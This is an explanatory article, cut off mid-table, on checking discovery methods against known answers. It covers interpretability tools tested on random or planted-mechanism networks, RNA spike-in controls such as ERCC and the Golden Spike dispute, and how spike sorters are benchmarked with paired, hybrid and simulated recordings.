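# Testing interpretability tools on known answers: lessons from spike-in controls, simulated recordings and planted signals

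## Why test a discovery tool on a known answer?

A discovery method takes a large body of measurements and returns a list of things they appear to contain, such as the genes whose activity differs between two tissues, the firing times of single neurons in a brain recording, or the few variables among thousands that affect an outcome. People use these methods to find things they couldn't find by looking, which also makes it hard to tell whether the list is right. One way to check is to run the method on material for which the correct answer, called the *ground truth*, is already known, either because someone built it in or because they measured it another way. Geneticists, neuroscientists and statisticians routinely test their methods this way. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how neural networks compute their outputs, have started to do the same.

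Weber, Saelens and colleagues (2019) warned in *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking* that the choice of method can significantly affect a study's conclusions. They counted almost 400 methods just for analysing data from single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures gene activity in individual cells.

### What interpretability tools look for

A neural network takes in text or an image as numbers, and each layer does arithmetic on them using *weights* set during training. The intermediate results are the network's *activations*. One structure researchers look for in the activations is a *feature*, a direction taken to represent one property of the input, such as the text being in French. Researchers use directions rather than single neurons because one artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This may be because networks represent more features than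 they have neurons.

A *circuit* is the subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out one task. A well-known example lets a small language model continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting C after A B C A B. One component copies information about each symbol to the next position, so the position holding C also contains information about B. When B appears again, a second component uses that information to locate C, and the model outputs it.

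The main tools differ in what they do to the activations:

- A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. If it succeeds, the information is there, but the network may never use it.
- A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features drawn from a large learned dictionary. Nobody has to say in advance which features to look for.
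- *Attribution* methods give each input or internal component a score for its influence on the output. Many of them use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when the component changes slightly, and so can be wrong about large changes.
- *Ablation* deletes a component's activation, for instance by setting it to zero, to see what breaks.
- *Activation patching* replaces an activation with its value from another input. When the aim is to test what that activation encodes, the same operation goes by the name *interchange intervention*.

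*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) illustrates patching with a model completing "the capital of France is". The experimenter replaces a component's activations with those recorded while the model read the same phrase about Italy. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the component helps determine which capital the model names. The experiment can't show which components handle what the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

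People need such tools even for a machine they made and whose every weight they can read, because developers specify how models learn and not what they learn (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce errors on examples, but it produces no description of the resulting algorithm. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the kind used to add hours on a clock. A person might do this with simple carries, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which express numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

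### Why a plausible result proves little

Someone who judged interpretability tools on that network by whether they found the carrying procedure would have marked down the tool that got it right. This can happen whenever we check discoveries against expectations. Weber and colleagues allow that a test may ask whether a method recovers earlier discoveries, but point out that this relies on those discoveries being valid. Checking whether several methods agree is not much safer, since methods that share an assumption may all make the same error.

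Experiments on the network help, but less than one might hope. Barez and colleagues trace successive explanations of what small networks learn when trained on group operations (a family of abstract arithmetic that includes clock sums). Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found both incomplete and gave an account that covered the two. These were careful studies of tiny models. Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions, and that faithful explanations are often hard to distinguish from plausible ones.

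*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is about how easily a plausible result can come from nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis picked out parts of the fish's brain as responding to the emotions in the pictures. This happened because a scan consists of thousands of small volumes and the analysis tests each one. If each test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, 10,000 tests will produce about ten false alarms. Bennett and colleagues had deliberately left out the usual correction for running many tests.

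*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model, with random weights. The network's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive, and a probe could predict the sentiment with better than trivial accuracy. Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations. The probe's result is harder to dismiss, because a random network still passes on information about the words in its input. A probe's accuracy should therefore be compared with what it achieves on a randomised network, not with chance.

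In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of this check on SAEs. They took models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models, and trained SAEs both on these and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They sampled 100 dictionary entries from each SAE. For each entry, a language model read passages on which the entry was active, wrote a description of it, and had to use the description to tell correctly marked passages from wrongly marked ones. The trained and randomised versions of the largest model scored about the same, though the randomised versions of the smallest model scored relatively low. A control in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each word scored near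 chance, which shows that the scoring procedure can produce a bad score.

Some of what the SAEs found in the random networks may have been real. Many entries there responded to one particular word or a few, and a description such as "active on the word *the*" can be accurate. Heap and colleagues suggest that the SAEs may have faithfully described the little that a random network does, which is to preserve structure already present in language. The score did not show whether anyone had found learned computation. A cruder measure did distinguish the trained models from the randomised ones, because entries became less tied to single words in later layers only in the trained models.

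### Kinds of known answer

A random network is a *negative control*, meaning material known to lack what the tool is meant to find, so any such finding is false. Heap's networks lacked learning but still had structure, so they are a negative control only for what is learned. Experimenters can also re-randomise a single block of a network or use a half-trained copy, and each removes something different. Negative controls expose false findings, but they can't show whether a tool would find the real thing if it were there. Testing that requires material known to contain it.

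A *spike-in* supplies a known answer by adding a known quantity of known material to a real sample before measurement. Geneticists, for instance, add synthetic RNA molecules at known concentrations. The added material goes through the same laboratory steps as the rest of the sample and is exposed to the same sources of error, but it may respond differently. *A benchmark for RNA-seq quantification pipelines* notes the criticism that spike-ins do not properly mimic real experimental data. A spike-in lacks *commutability* if it does not respond to the measurement procedure as natural material does. Microbiologists go further and mix an entire sample from known organisms, so they know every ingredient. But Mangul, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Systematic benchmarking of omics computational tools*, caution that these mock communities are artificial and usually have far fewer members than real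 ones.

Another option is to insert known synthetic events into real data after measurement, producing *hybrid data*. Weber and colleagues favour this approach because it keeps realistic variability and correlation while still providing a ground truth. However, the inserted events did not pass through the measuring instrument, so the test does not cover errors that arise there.

*Full simulation* gives the experimenter control of everything. Data are free and unlimited, and the experimenter can weaken the signal until the method stops finding it reliably, which gives the method's *detection limit*. Researchers disagree about how much weight the results deserve. Mangul and colleagues hold that simulated data will always be less complex than real data, and that the model behind a simulation can favour some algorithms over others. The danger of such bias is greatest when developers test their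 own tools, a situation Mangul and colleagues call the self-assessment trap. *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* compares simulations to laboratory and animal studies in medicine, which are indispensable in many situations but leave one unsure what will happen in patients. Sandve and Greiff (2022), in *Access to ground truth at unconstrained size makes simulated data as indispensable*, defend simulation more strongly and object to a journal's rule that papers on new methods must include real biological data. They want the two kinds of data treated as complementary, which seems right because each makes up for the other's weaknesses.

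Finally, one can make an *independent measurement* of the same thing with a different and preferably better instrument. The better instrument tends to be expensive. In 2019, the highly accurate Sanger method of reading DNA cost about 250 times as much per read as less accurate platforms, according to Mangul and colleagues. The better instrument may also be imperfect. Quantitative PCR, the usual gold standard for measuring gene activity, deviates by roughly 5–10% across various targets.

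Interpretability has no obvious counterpart to this last kind. A biologist who doubts one instrument can buy another, but an interpretability researcher already has the exact value of every weight and activation, and lacks a correct account of them. So researchers have mostly had to create their own known answers. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways earlier researchers coped with not knowing the true circuits. Some relied on qualitative evidence, including circuits worked out by hand, which takes a lot of work and may be unreliable. Others built networks whose circuits they knew. A *planted mechanism* is a computation or behaviour that someone deliberately builds or trains into a network to test whether a tool can find it, for example by compiling a program into the weights. When researchers plant a behaviour in order to study it, they call the result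 a *model organism*, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology.

### Scoring when only part of the answer is known

Given a complete ground truth, scoring is easy. *Recall* is the share of true items that the method finds, and *precision* is the share of its findings that are true. The *false discovery proportion* (FDP) is the share of findings in one particular analysis that are false, which makes it one minus precision. (By convention it is zero when there are no findings.)

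The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected value of the FDP over repeated analyses, so the FDP in any one analysis can be much higher than the FDR. For example, if a method makes no false findings in nine analyses out of ten, but half its findings in the tenth are false, its FDR is 5% while the FDP in the tenth analysis is 50%. Weber and colleagues recommend checking whether a method run at a nominal threshold such as 5% actually achieves that error rate.

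The false positive rate is a third measure, the share of false candidates that a method wrongly accepts. If 100 of 10,000 candidates are real, and a method accepts 80 of those and 1% of the other 9,900, it reports 80 true findings and 99 false ones. Most of its findings are wrong even though its false positive rate is only 1%. Searches inside neural networks also tend to involve many candidates, few of them relevant to the question.

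Now suppose someone plants 20 items in a language model, and a tool reports 100 findings, of which 15 match planted items. Recall on the planted items is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Precision is unknown, because the model also learned a great deal that nobody planted, and some or all of the other 85 findings may be real structure of that kind. Precision could be anywhere from 15%, if all 85 are false, to 100%, if all are real, so the FDP could be anywhere from 0 to 85%.

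The 75% recall also covers only the planted items. If the model contains 380 natural items, the tool has found 100 of 400 items, or 25%, even if all 100 findings are true. The 75% applies to natural items only if they are about as easy to find as planted ones.

Treating the 85 as errors would also distort comparisons between tools. If a second tool found the same 15 planted items and reported only five other things, its precision would be 75%, compared with 15% for the first tool. Yet the first tool is better if the extra findings are real. Scoring a benchmark this way encourages developers to build tools that ignore everything except planted material.

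Geneticists have the same problem with reference sets. The Genome in a Bottle Consortium listed the variants in a human genome by reconciling the results of five sequencing technologies, seven programs for aligning the reads and three for calling variants. Disagreements among these could leave gaps in the list. Mangul and colleagues explain that some variants present in the sample are missing from the list, and that ignoring this leads to miscounting a method's errors.

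One response is to score only the cases where the answer is reasonably certain. *A benchmark for RNA-seq quantification pipelines* used a separate experiment with microarrays, an older technology, to identify genes that clearly differed between two cell lines and genes that showed little sign of differing. It left out the "grey area" between them. This works because the second group serves as a set of presumed negatives. The example of the 20 planted items has no such set. If the experimenter drops the 85 unexplained findings, only the 15 matches remain, and any tool would have 100% precision.

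Running the tool on a copy of the model from before the planting helps a little. If the tool finds "matches" to the planted items there too, the rule for counting a match is too loose and the 75% is inflated. If the 85 other findings turn up in the copy, the planting did not cause them, but they could still be either natural structure or artefacts that the tool produces on any network. To estimate how many are false, the experimenter has to either add known negatives to the search, a technique called *entrapment*, or build the whole network from a known program so that it contains nothing unplanned. Gupta and colleagues object that most weights and activations in networks compiled this way are zero, which makes them quite unlike the trained networks that people want to understand.

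## How do RNA spike-ins work, and how have they misled?

A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, so the amount of a gene's RNA in a sample indicates how active the gene is. RNA sequencing measures those amounts indirectly. A laboratory extracts the RNA, keeps the type being studied (usually messenger RNA, which carries the instructions for proteins), copies it into DNA fragments and multiplies them. Each of these steps, together called library preparation, can lose some molecules more easily than others. A machine then reads short stretches of millions of the fragments, and software matches each read to a gene and counts the reads per gene. A gene's count therefore depends not only on how much of its RNA was present, but also on the RNA's length and sequence and the total number of reads.

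The standard set of spike-ins was developed because of problems with microarrays, which are chips covered in short DNA probes. Fluorescently labelled RNA sticks to the probes, and the brightness of a spot indicates the amount of RNA. Early microarray results often could not be reproduced or reconciled with each other. In 2003 industry leaders took the problem to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which then hosted a consortium of companies, agencies and universities to develop controls, according to NIST's *External RNA Controls Consortium*. The consortium and its controls are both called ERCC.

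### A known dose in every sample

The consortium assembled 176 DNA sequences from which laboratories could make RNA, and NIST now distributes 96 of them as a reference material, according to *Evaluation of the External RNA Controls Consortium (ERCC) reference material* (Pine, Munro and colleagues, 2016). Some of the sequences are artificial, and others come from a soil bacterium and a deep-sea vent microbe, so software should not confuse a control with a gene of the organism under study. *Synthetic spike-in standards for RNA-seq experiments* (Jiang, Schlesinger and colleagues, 2011) reports that when the controls were sequenced alone, less than 0.01% of the reads matched the human genome.

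The controls vary in length and composition, as natural RNAs do. The most abundant control in the mixture is about a million (2^20) times as concentrated as the rarest, which roughly matches the spread between common and rare RNAs in a cell.

A control tests only the steps it goes through, so Jiang and colleagues advise adding it as early as possible. But many laboratories isolate messenger RNA by capturing the long tail of repeated adenine (one of RNA's four chemical letters) that most of it carries. The ERCC controls have tails of only about 20 to 26 letters, and this step recovers them poorly, so they lack commutability for it. Jiang and colleagues therefore added the controls after this step, so their experiment could not detect errors made in it.

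### The dose-response line and the detection limit

Jiang and colleagues sequenced one library of pure ERCC controls, five libraries of controls mixed with fruit-fly RNA, and 44 of controls mixed with human RNA at 2%. They plotted the reads for each control against the amount added. On logarithmic axes, the points lay close to a straight line across six orders of magnitude, with a correlation above 0.96. In the pure library the slope was 0.95, so doubling the amount of an RNA multiplied its reads by about 1.93.

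Such a line can be used to convert read counts into numbers of molecules. Jiang and colleagues combined it with the amount of RNA they had extracted per fly cell, and calculated that one copy per cell corresponded to 4.4 units (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 5.7) on a common scale that adjusts counts for RNA length and total reads. Of the 15,111 transcripts they detected in those cells, 44% fell below 4 units, or less than about one copy per cell.

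The low end of the line gives the detection limit. Sequencing draws molecules roughly at random, so a control expected to yield λ reads will yield at least one with probability 1 − e^(−λ). That probability is 63% for one expected read and 95% for three. In the pure library, six controls went undetected. Five were among the rarest in the mixture, and even under ideal sampling each had only a 30% to 90% chance of appearing. The sixth had a more than 99% chance. It was one of the shortest controls, at 274 letters, and probably folds up on itself, so Jiang and colleagues suspect that it was lost when they sorted fragments by size. A detection limit stated only as an amount would have been wrong for that molecule.

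Detecting an RNA is also easier than reconstructing it. In simulations, reads covering a transcript five times over were enough to reach 99% of its sequence, but the real controls needed eightfold coverage because the reads were uneven. From this, Jiang and colleagues calculated that discovering a transcript present at one copy per fly cell takes at least 68 million reads, or 6.8 billion if only 1% of the cells in a tissue contain it.

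High correlations make the method look more accurate than it is. When concentrations span a million-fold range, the measurement of an RNA can be off by a factor of two and still sit close to the trend line. Jiang and colleagues compared individual controls between two human libraries and found that the counts varied significantly more than random sampling would predict, even though the overall correlation was 0.99. Separate sequencing runs of one library didn't show this extra variation, so it must have come from library preparation. The counts also had consistent biases related to RNA length and composition, so comparing the same RNA across two samples is safer than comparing two different RNAs within one sample.

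### Known ratios, and mistakes in the controls

Most experiments test whether a gene is more active in one sample than in another. Checking the accuracy of such comparisons requires the same control at different known doses. Pine and colleagues divided the controls into five subpools, A to E, and combined them into four pools. Subpool A stayed constant across the pools as a reference. The other four followed a Latin square, so that each appeared exactly once at each of four proportions.

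| Subpool | Pool 12 | Pool 13 | Pool 14 | Pool 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| C | 15% | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| D | 25% | 40% | 10% | 15% |
| E | 40% | 10% | 15% | 25% |

Comparing any two pools gives a set of known ratios between 1.5 and 4, some upward and some downward. Pine and colleagues added each pool to human liver RNA and measured the four samples on four microarray platforms and two sequencing platforms. The microarrays underestimated the ratios for both the rarest and the most abundant controls, because background glow adds the same amount to both samples when a control is rare, and the probes fill up when it is abundant. Sequencing has no such ceiling, but its ratios for rare controls scattered above and below the true values.

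The design also exposed faults in the controls. Each control should have given a stronger signal in the pools that contained more of it. ERCC-00113 failed this test on every platform, with its highest signal in the pool that should have contained the least. Its pattern matched a different subpool, so someone had probably put it in the wrong one. Seven others were mirror-image sequences, which the microarrays could not detect, and Pine and colleagues left them out. Jiang and colleagues had already suspected mixing errors in two controls. With a single platform, it would have been hard to tell a faulty control from a faulty instrument.

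The commercial product is simpler and consists of two mixtures of the same 92 controls, divided into four groups of 23. One group has the same concentration in both mixtures, and the others differ by ratios of 4:1, 1:1.5 and 1:2. A laboratory comparing two samples adds a different mixture to each, so 69 controls should show a difference and 23 should not.

NIST's software for analysing these mixtures, the erccdashboard, measures how well an experiment separates changed controls from unchanged ones. One measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen changed control ranks above a randomly chosen unchanged one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Another is the limit of detection of ratios, the lowest read count at which an experiment reliably detects a given change at a chosen false discovery rate. The limit of detection is often more informative. In one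 experiment on rats, the AUC was above 0.95 for all three ratios, but the limits differed considerably because detecting a small change takes many more reads than detecting a large one.

In 2014 the software's developers applied it to identical pairs of human samples that 12 laboratories had sequenced. Eleven laboratories performed about equally well. The twelfth had an AUC below 0.7 for the 1:1.5 ratio, and the software could not calculate a detection limit for that ratio. The controls revealed a problem but not its cause. Further checks found unusually many duplicate reads, which suggested that the laboratory's libraries had contained too few distinct molecules.

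### What the ERCC controls cannot test

Many genes produce several versions of their RNA, called isoforms, by joining different combinations of segments called exons. If one isoform contains exons 1, 2 and 3 and another contains only 1 and 3, a read from exon 1 could have come from either. Software has to divide such reads between the two, and it may do this badly. Each ERCC control has only one exon and one isoform, so its reads don't need to be divided. A program could therefore measure every ERCC control perfectly and still get the isoforms of real genes wrong.

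The biotechnology company Lexogen sells a set of controls to fill this gap, the spike-in RNA variants, or SIRVs. The set contains 69 synthetic isoforms with known sequences and amounts. Lexogen's *What is the difference between the ERCCs and the SIRVs?* also describes longer controls that the company makes, of 4,000 to 12,000 letters, whereas the longest ERCC control has about 2,000. Lexogen suggests that users can extrapolate from the controls to the rest of the sample, which again assumes that the synthetic isoforms are about as hard to tell apart as the natural ones.

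### From checking a method to correcting the data

Researchers also use spike-ins to correct their data, which requires much more of the controls. Raw counts from two samples are not comparable, because one sample may have received more reads. Researchers usually adjust for this by *normalisation*, which rescales the samples on the assumption that most genes have not changed and that the cells contain about the same total amount of RNA. They cannot check this assumption from the sequencing data, which give only proportions. If a drug doubles the output of every gene, each gene keeps its share of the reads and the drug seems to have had no effect.

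Spike-ins can reveal the doubling. Suppose a laboratory adds one unit of spike-in to untreated cells containing 99 units of RNA, and one unit to the same number of treated cells, which contain 198. The spike-ins' share of the reads falls from 1% to about 0.5%. Rescaling the samples until the spike-in counts match then doubles the gene counts in the treated sample. But if someone accidentally pipettes two units into the treated sample, the spike-ins make up 1% of both samples and rescaling no longer reveals the doubling. That mistake would only make the experiment look worse than it was if the spike-ins were used as a check, but when they are used to correct the data, it changes the result for every gene.

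Total RNA does sometimes change. Lovén and colleagues normalised to spike-ins and reported in 2012 that cells overexpressing the cancer gene c-Myc have higher levels of 90% of all transcripts. Athanasiadou, Neymotin and colleagues (2019), in *A complete statistical model for calibration of RNA-seq counts using external spike-ins*, describe this as the first demonstration that the usual assumption can fail. But Risso, Ngai and colleagues (2014), in *Normalization of RNA-seq data using factor analysis of control genes or samples*, point out that the data had no replicates, so nobody could tell how much the spike-ins varied by chance.

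Risso and colleagues set out two conditions for trusting spike-ins in this role. The biology under study must not affect their counts, and technical disturbances must affect them the same way they affect genes. They tested both conditions on two datasets. One compared a standard mixture of human RNA with RNA from human brain, with 64 technical replicates of each. The other compared nerve cells from three drug-treated and three untreated pools of zebrafish. In both datasets, the share of reads that went to spike-ins differed greatly from its intended value. It was consistently higher in the brain RNA than in the mixture, and higher in treated fish than in untreated ones.

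The difference between the human samples may be partly real. The developers of the erccdashboard attribute it to the brain sample's lower proportion of messenger RNA. The laboratories had added spike-ins in proportion to total RNA, so once they removed the other kinds of RNA, the spike-ins made up a larger share of what was left in that sample. The zebrafish results are harder to explain this way. When Risso and colleagues compared two untreated samples, the spike-ins had shifted relative to the genes, and normalising by them made the fish's genes generally appear more active in one sample than in the other. The standard ways of normalising by spike-ins also gave biased estimates for the human samples, which Risso and colleagues could check against quantitative PCR.

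Risso and colleagues still found a use for the controls. Standard normalisation assumes that a disturbance changes spike-ins and genes by the same amount. Their method, RUV ("remove unwanted variation"), uses the controls only to work out how a disturbance varies from sample to sample, then estimates separately how strongly it affects each gene. RUV gave sensible results even with the ERCC controls, of which only 59 out of 92 had enough reads to use. It worked better with a larger set of ordinary genes that seemed not to change.

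Tung, Blischak and colleagues (2017), in *Batch effects and the effective design of single-cell gene expression studies*, found a similar problem in single cells. They took stem cells from three people, processed three batches per person and added the same dose of ERCC controls to every cell. They discarded one batch that contained far too much of the controls, which they blamed on a pipetting error. In the rest, differences between people should not have affected the controls, since nobody's cells had made them. Yet for a typical control, the person explained 9% of the variation and the batch 5%. These percentages are rough because they come from only three people and eight batches, but if the controls vary with the person, using them to remove batch effects could also remove some of the difference between people. Tung and colleagues recommend adding natural RNA from a distant species, such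 as fruit-fly RNA to human cells, because it has longer tails and many more usable genes.

Athanasiadou and colleagues defend spike-ins for cases where total RNA changes, and their procedure avoids some of these problems. They count the cells, add a fixed amount of spike-in when they break the cells open, and do not use the tails to select or copy RNA. The calculation is short. If a library contains y reads of a gene, its estimated abundance is

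z = y × n / (f × L),

where L is the total number of spike-in reads in that library, f is the share of those reads that one reference spike-in usually receives, and n is the known amount of that spike-in. Different RNAs yield different numbers of reads per molecule, so z allows comparisons of one gene between samples but does not give its absolute number of molecules. In yeast growing at three speeds, and in embryonic cells of a sea squirt, the method detected a general rise in gene activity that ordinary normalisation assumes away. The formula still depends entirely on L, and so on every sample receiving the right dose.

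Tran and Might (2021) acknowledge in *cdev* that researchers still disagree about normalising data by spike-ins. But they collected public datasets with spike-ins and judged other methods against that normalisation, treating it as the correct answer. They kept only the controls with enough reads in every sample, which left between 7 and 37 per dataset. Selecting well-measured controls reduces noise, but it doesn't address the objection that controls and genes may respond differently. If they do, this test penalises a method that handles the genes correctly.

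### The Golden Spike dispute

A control experiment can go wrong even when every ingredient is known. By the early 2000s, microarray researchers had dozens of analysis methods and few ways to choose between them. The existing test data contained 42 or fewer spike-ins in a background of unknown RNA. In *Preferred analysis methods for Affymetrix GeneChips*, Choe, Boutros and colleagues (2005) therefore made a sample entirely from 3,860 known fruit-fly RNAs. The dataset became known as the Golden Spike.

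They prepared two versions. In the "spike" version, 1,309 of the RNAs were between 1.2 and 4 times as concentrated as in the "constant" version, and the other 2,551 were equally concentrated in both. They put each version on three chips. A chip measures each RNA with a group of probes called a probe set. Of the 14,010 probe sets, 1,331 corresponded to raised RNAs, 2,535 to equal ones and 10,131 to RNAs that were in neither sample, while 13 were ambiguous. The dataset had far more known positives and negatives than any earlier one.

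Choe and colleagues ran about 150 combinations of processing steps. The best found about 70% of the raised RNAs before the share of false findings reached 10%. It found 93% of the RNAs raised twofold or more, but none of those raised 1.2-fold. Researchers rely on software to estimate how many of their findings are false, and the result that caused the argument was that these estimates were much too low. When the software estimated a false discovery rate of 5%, the true rate was 18%, and when it estimated 10%, the true rate was 30%.

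If this were generally true, many published gene lists would contain several times more errors than estimated. Two statisticians, Dabney and Storey, replied in 2006 that the data were at fault. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing has changed. Standard estimates of the false discovery rate therefore assume that p-values for unchanged genes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 5% of them below 0.05. In the Golden Spike data, the p-values of the supposedly unchanged genes bunched towards zero, so by the usual tests even the negative controls appeared to differ.

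Everyone in the dispute came to accept this observation, but they disagreed about its cause. Dabney and Storey blamed the replication, because Choe's team had mixed each version only once and then divided it among three chips. If one mixture had accidentally received a little more of some RNA, all three of its chips would show the same excess, and a statistical test would mistake it for a real difference. Dabney and Storey simulated such an experiment and got p-values that bunched in the same way.

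The experimenters replied that this could not have happened to the unchanged RNAs, because they had combined them all into one pool before dividing it between the two versions. A pipetting error, which they put at less than 0.3%, would have shifted all the unchanged RNAs together, and normalisation would have removed the shift. They said the simulation had assumed far more variation than the procedure could have produced, and reported that with realistic values the p-values were evenly distributed.

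Irizarry, Cope and Wu (2006), in *Feature-level exploration of a published Affymetrix GeneChip control dataset*, looked at the raw signals and found other faults. Many concentrations were unrealistically high. About 10% of the genes on the chip had changed, all upwards, while most processing methods assume that few genes change or that increases and decreases balance. Among the "unchanged" genes, RNAs present in equal amounts in both versions formed a separate cluster that seemed lower in the spike version, while RNAs absent from both did not. Irizarry and colleagues plotted 100 randomly chosen pairs of chips from a public archive and found no such cluster. They warned that some of the "false positives" in the original scoring might reflect real differences in the data.

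In a reply printed with that letter, the experimenters defended the imbalance. They argued that nobody can verify in an ordinary experiment that few genes changed or that the changes balanced. A method built on those assumptions will do well on data presumed to satisfy them, so the test is circular. They added that comparisons between different tissues, or between healthy and infected animals, might well be as lopsided as the Golden Spike. This seems fair, and Irizarry and colleagues had themselves observed that such experiments were becoming more common. It supports using the dataset to test methods for lopsided comparisons, but does not show that error estimates fail in general.

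The most detailed examination came from Gaile and Miecznikowski (2007), in *Putative null distributions corresponding to tests of differential expression*. They recalculated the p-values for all 152 processed versions of the data and found them uneven in every version, so the problem did not come from choosing the ten best. The unevenness varied with the brightness of the signal. Dabney and Storey's explanation did not predict this, but it would follow if the processing had failed to put the two sets of chips on the same scale. Gaile and Miecznikowski also found that the original analysis had mistakenly grouped the absent RNAs with the equal ones as negatives. Correcting this made the p-values more even, though not fully. They agreed with Dabney and Storey that, with the processing methods then available, nobody should use the Golden Spike to judge methods for controlling the false discovery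 rate.

The problem may not have been limited to this dataset. *Fisher's combined p-value for detecting differentially expressed genes using Affymetrix expression arrays* reports unevenly distributed p-values for unchanged genes in other spike-in datasets, and signs of the same problem in ordinary biological data. This somewhat supports the original warning about error estimates, even though the Golden Spike was a poor way to measure the size of the errors.

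One of the original experimenters, Marc Halfon, later helped build a replacement, the Platinum Spike, which Zhu, Miecznikowski and Halfon (2010), in *Preferred analysis methods for Affymetrix GeneChips. II*, describe. It answered the criticisms one by one:

- It used 18 chips instead of six, with three separately labelled samples per condition and three chips for each sample.
- Of its 5,749 RNAs, 1,146 went up and 947 went down, and both conditions contained the same total amount of RNA.
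- The team adjusted the doses until the signals were as bright as in typical experiments.

Zhu and colleagues ran more than 40,000 combinations of methods on the Platinum Spike data, and some of the earlier recommendations changed. Each probe on these chips has a partner with one wrong letter, meant to measure how much unrelated RNA sticks. Methods that corrected for the partner's signal had done best on the Golden Spike, but ignoring the partner was consistently best on the Platinum Spike. An extra round of normalisation, which had clearly helped on the earlier dataset, made little difference on the new one. The balance of increases and decreases in RNA strongly affected which methods did well, so a researcher who trusted either dataset alone could have chosen the wrong method for an experiment that resembled the other.

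This is also why the Golden Spike remained in use. *Variation-preserving normalization unveils blind spots in gene expression profiling* tested its methods on both datasets. It listed the known faults of the Golden Spike, the older of the two, but kept it to check whether the methods still worked when many genes change and most of the changes go the same way.

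## How are spike sorters tested when recordings rarely come with answers?

Neuroscientists can't add a neuron of known activity to a living brain the way a geneticist adds known RNA to a sample, so they have had to find other ways to check the software they use to interpret brain recordings.

Neurons signal with *spikes*, electrical pulses that last about two milliseconds. A fine probe in the brain picks up spikes from many neurons at once, mixed with noise. *Spike sorting* means working out which spikes came from the same neuron, and the programs that do it are *spike sorters*. A *unit* is a set of spikes that a sorter attributes to one neuron. Sorting is possible because a neuron's spikes have a characteristic shape and are strongest at the recording sites closest to it, and modern probes have many sites (the widely used Neuropixels 1.0 records from 384).

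Most sorters follow similar steps, which Garcia, Halcrow and colleagues (2026) set out in *Opening the black box toward a modular approach to spike sorting*. The software filters the signal, sometimes corrects for movement of the probe, and picks out peaks that look like spikes. It reduces each peak to a few numbers and groups similar peaks into clusters, which should correspond to neurons. It then averages the spikes in each cluster to get a *template*, and searches the recording again for places where the templates fit. This last step, template matching, can separate overlapping spikes and supplies the final spike times.

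Spike-sorting errors can be mistaken for real findings. For example, two neurons may seem to interact because the sorter assigned some of one neuron's spikes to the other. Yet Magland, Jun and colleagues (2020) report in *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters* that laboratories often chose a sorter because it was easy to install or because they had always used it.

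### Where the known answers come from

In a *paired recording*, a second electrode touches or enters one neuron near the probe and records that neuron's spikes separately. The probe's signal is entirely real, but a sorter may report hundreds of units from it, and the second electrode can confirm only one. Many attempts also fail. *A Study of Deep Clustering in Spike Sorting* describes a dataset for which researchers targeted 43 neurons in anaesthetised rats. Only 21 produced clear spikes on the probe, and only 10 produced spikes larger than 50 microvolts, against typical background noise of about 10 microvolts.

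A *hybrid recording* is a real recording with artificial spikes added. Pachitariu, Sridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Spike sorting with Kilosort4*, took the spike shapes of well-isolated neurons from real recordings and added copies of them at a different height on the probe. This gave them 300 known neurons from three recordings, with real noise and background activity. *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data* advises adding only a few artificial neurons at a time, since too many would change the properties of the recording. Showing that one sorter is better than another can therefore take many runs.

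The added neurons are copies of neurons that someone had already isolated, so faint or easily confused ones are probably under-represented. *Drift*, the movement of the probe relative to the brain, causes another problem. The artificial spikes have to move with the real ones, so the experimenter must first estimate the movement. Garcia and colleagues point out that this favours any sorter that uses the same method to correct for drift.

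The third option is to simulate the whole recording, often with a program called MEArec. For example, in *Benchmarking spike source localization algorithms in high density probes*, the experimenters used 13 detailed computer models of rat neurons to calculate what the neurons' spikes would look like on a 384-site probe. They picked 50 of the resulting templates and generated a list of firing times for each. Then they placed a copy of each template at each of its firing times, varied the size of the copies slightly, and added random noise.

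In a simulation, the experimenter knows every spike of every neuron and so can count false detections, which is not possible with a paired or hybrid recording. But the *MEArec* paper acknowledges that its simulator simplifies *bursts*, rapid runs of spikes during which a neuron's spikes change size and shape. The simulator's default cell models come from the cortex of juvenile rats, although users can supply others.

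### Scoring by best match

A sorter does not know which true neuron each of its units represents, so the tester has to pair them up. Magland and colleagues compare every true neuron with every unit. A true spike is matched if the unit contains a spike within one millisecond of it. The neuron's other spikes are missed, and the unit's other spikes are false. Then

accuracy = matched / (matched + missed + false),

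and the neuron receives the score of whichever unit has the highest accuracy. Suppose a neuron fires 100 times and the sorter reports three units nearby:

| Unit | Spikes in unit | Matched | Missed | False | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 80/110 = 73% |
| B | 18 | 18 | 82 | 0 | 18/100 = 18% |
| C | 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0% |

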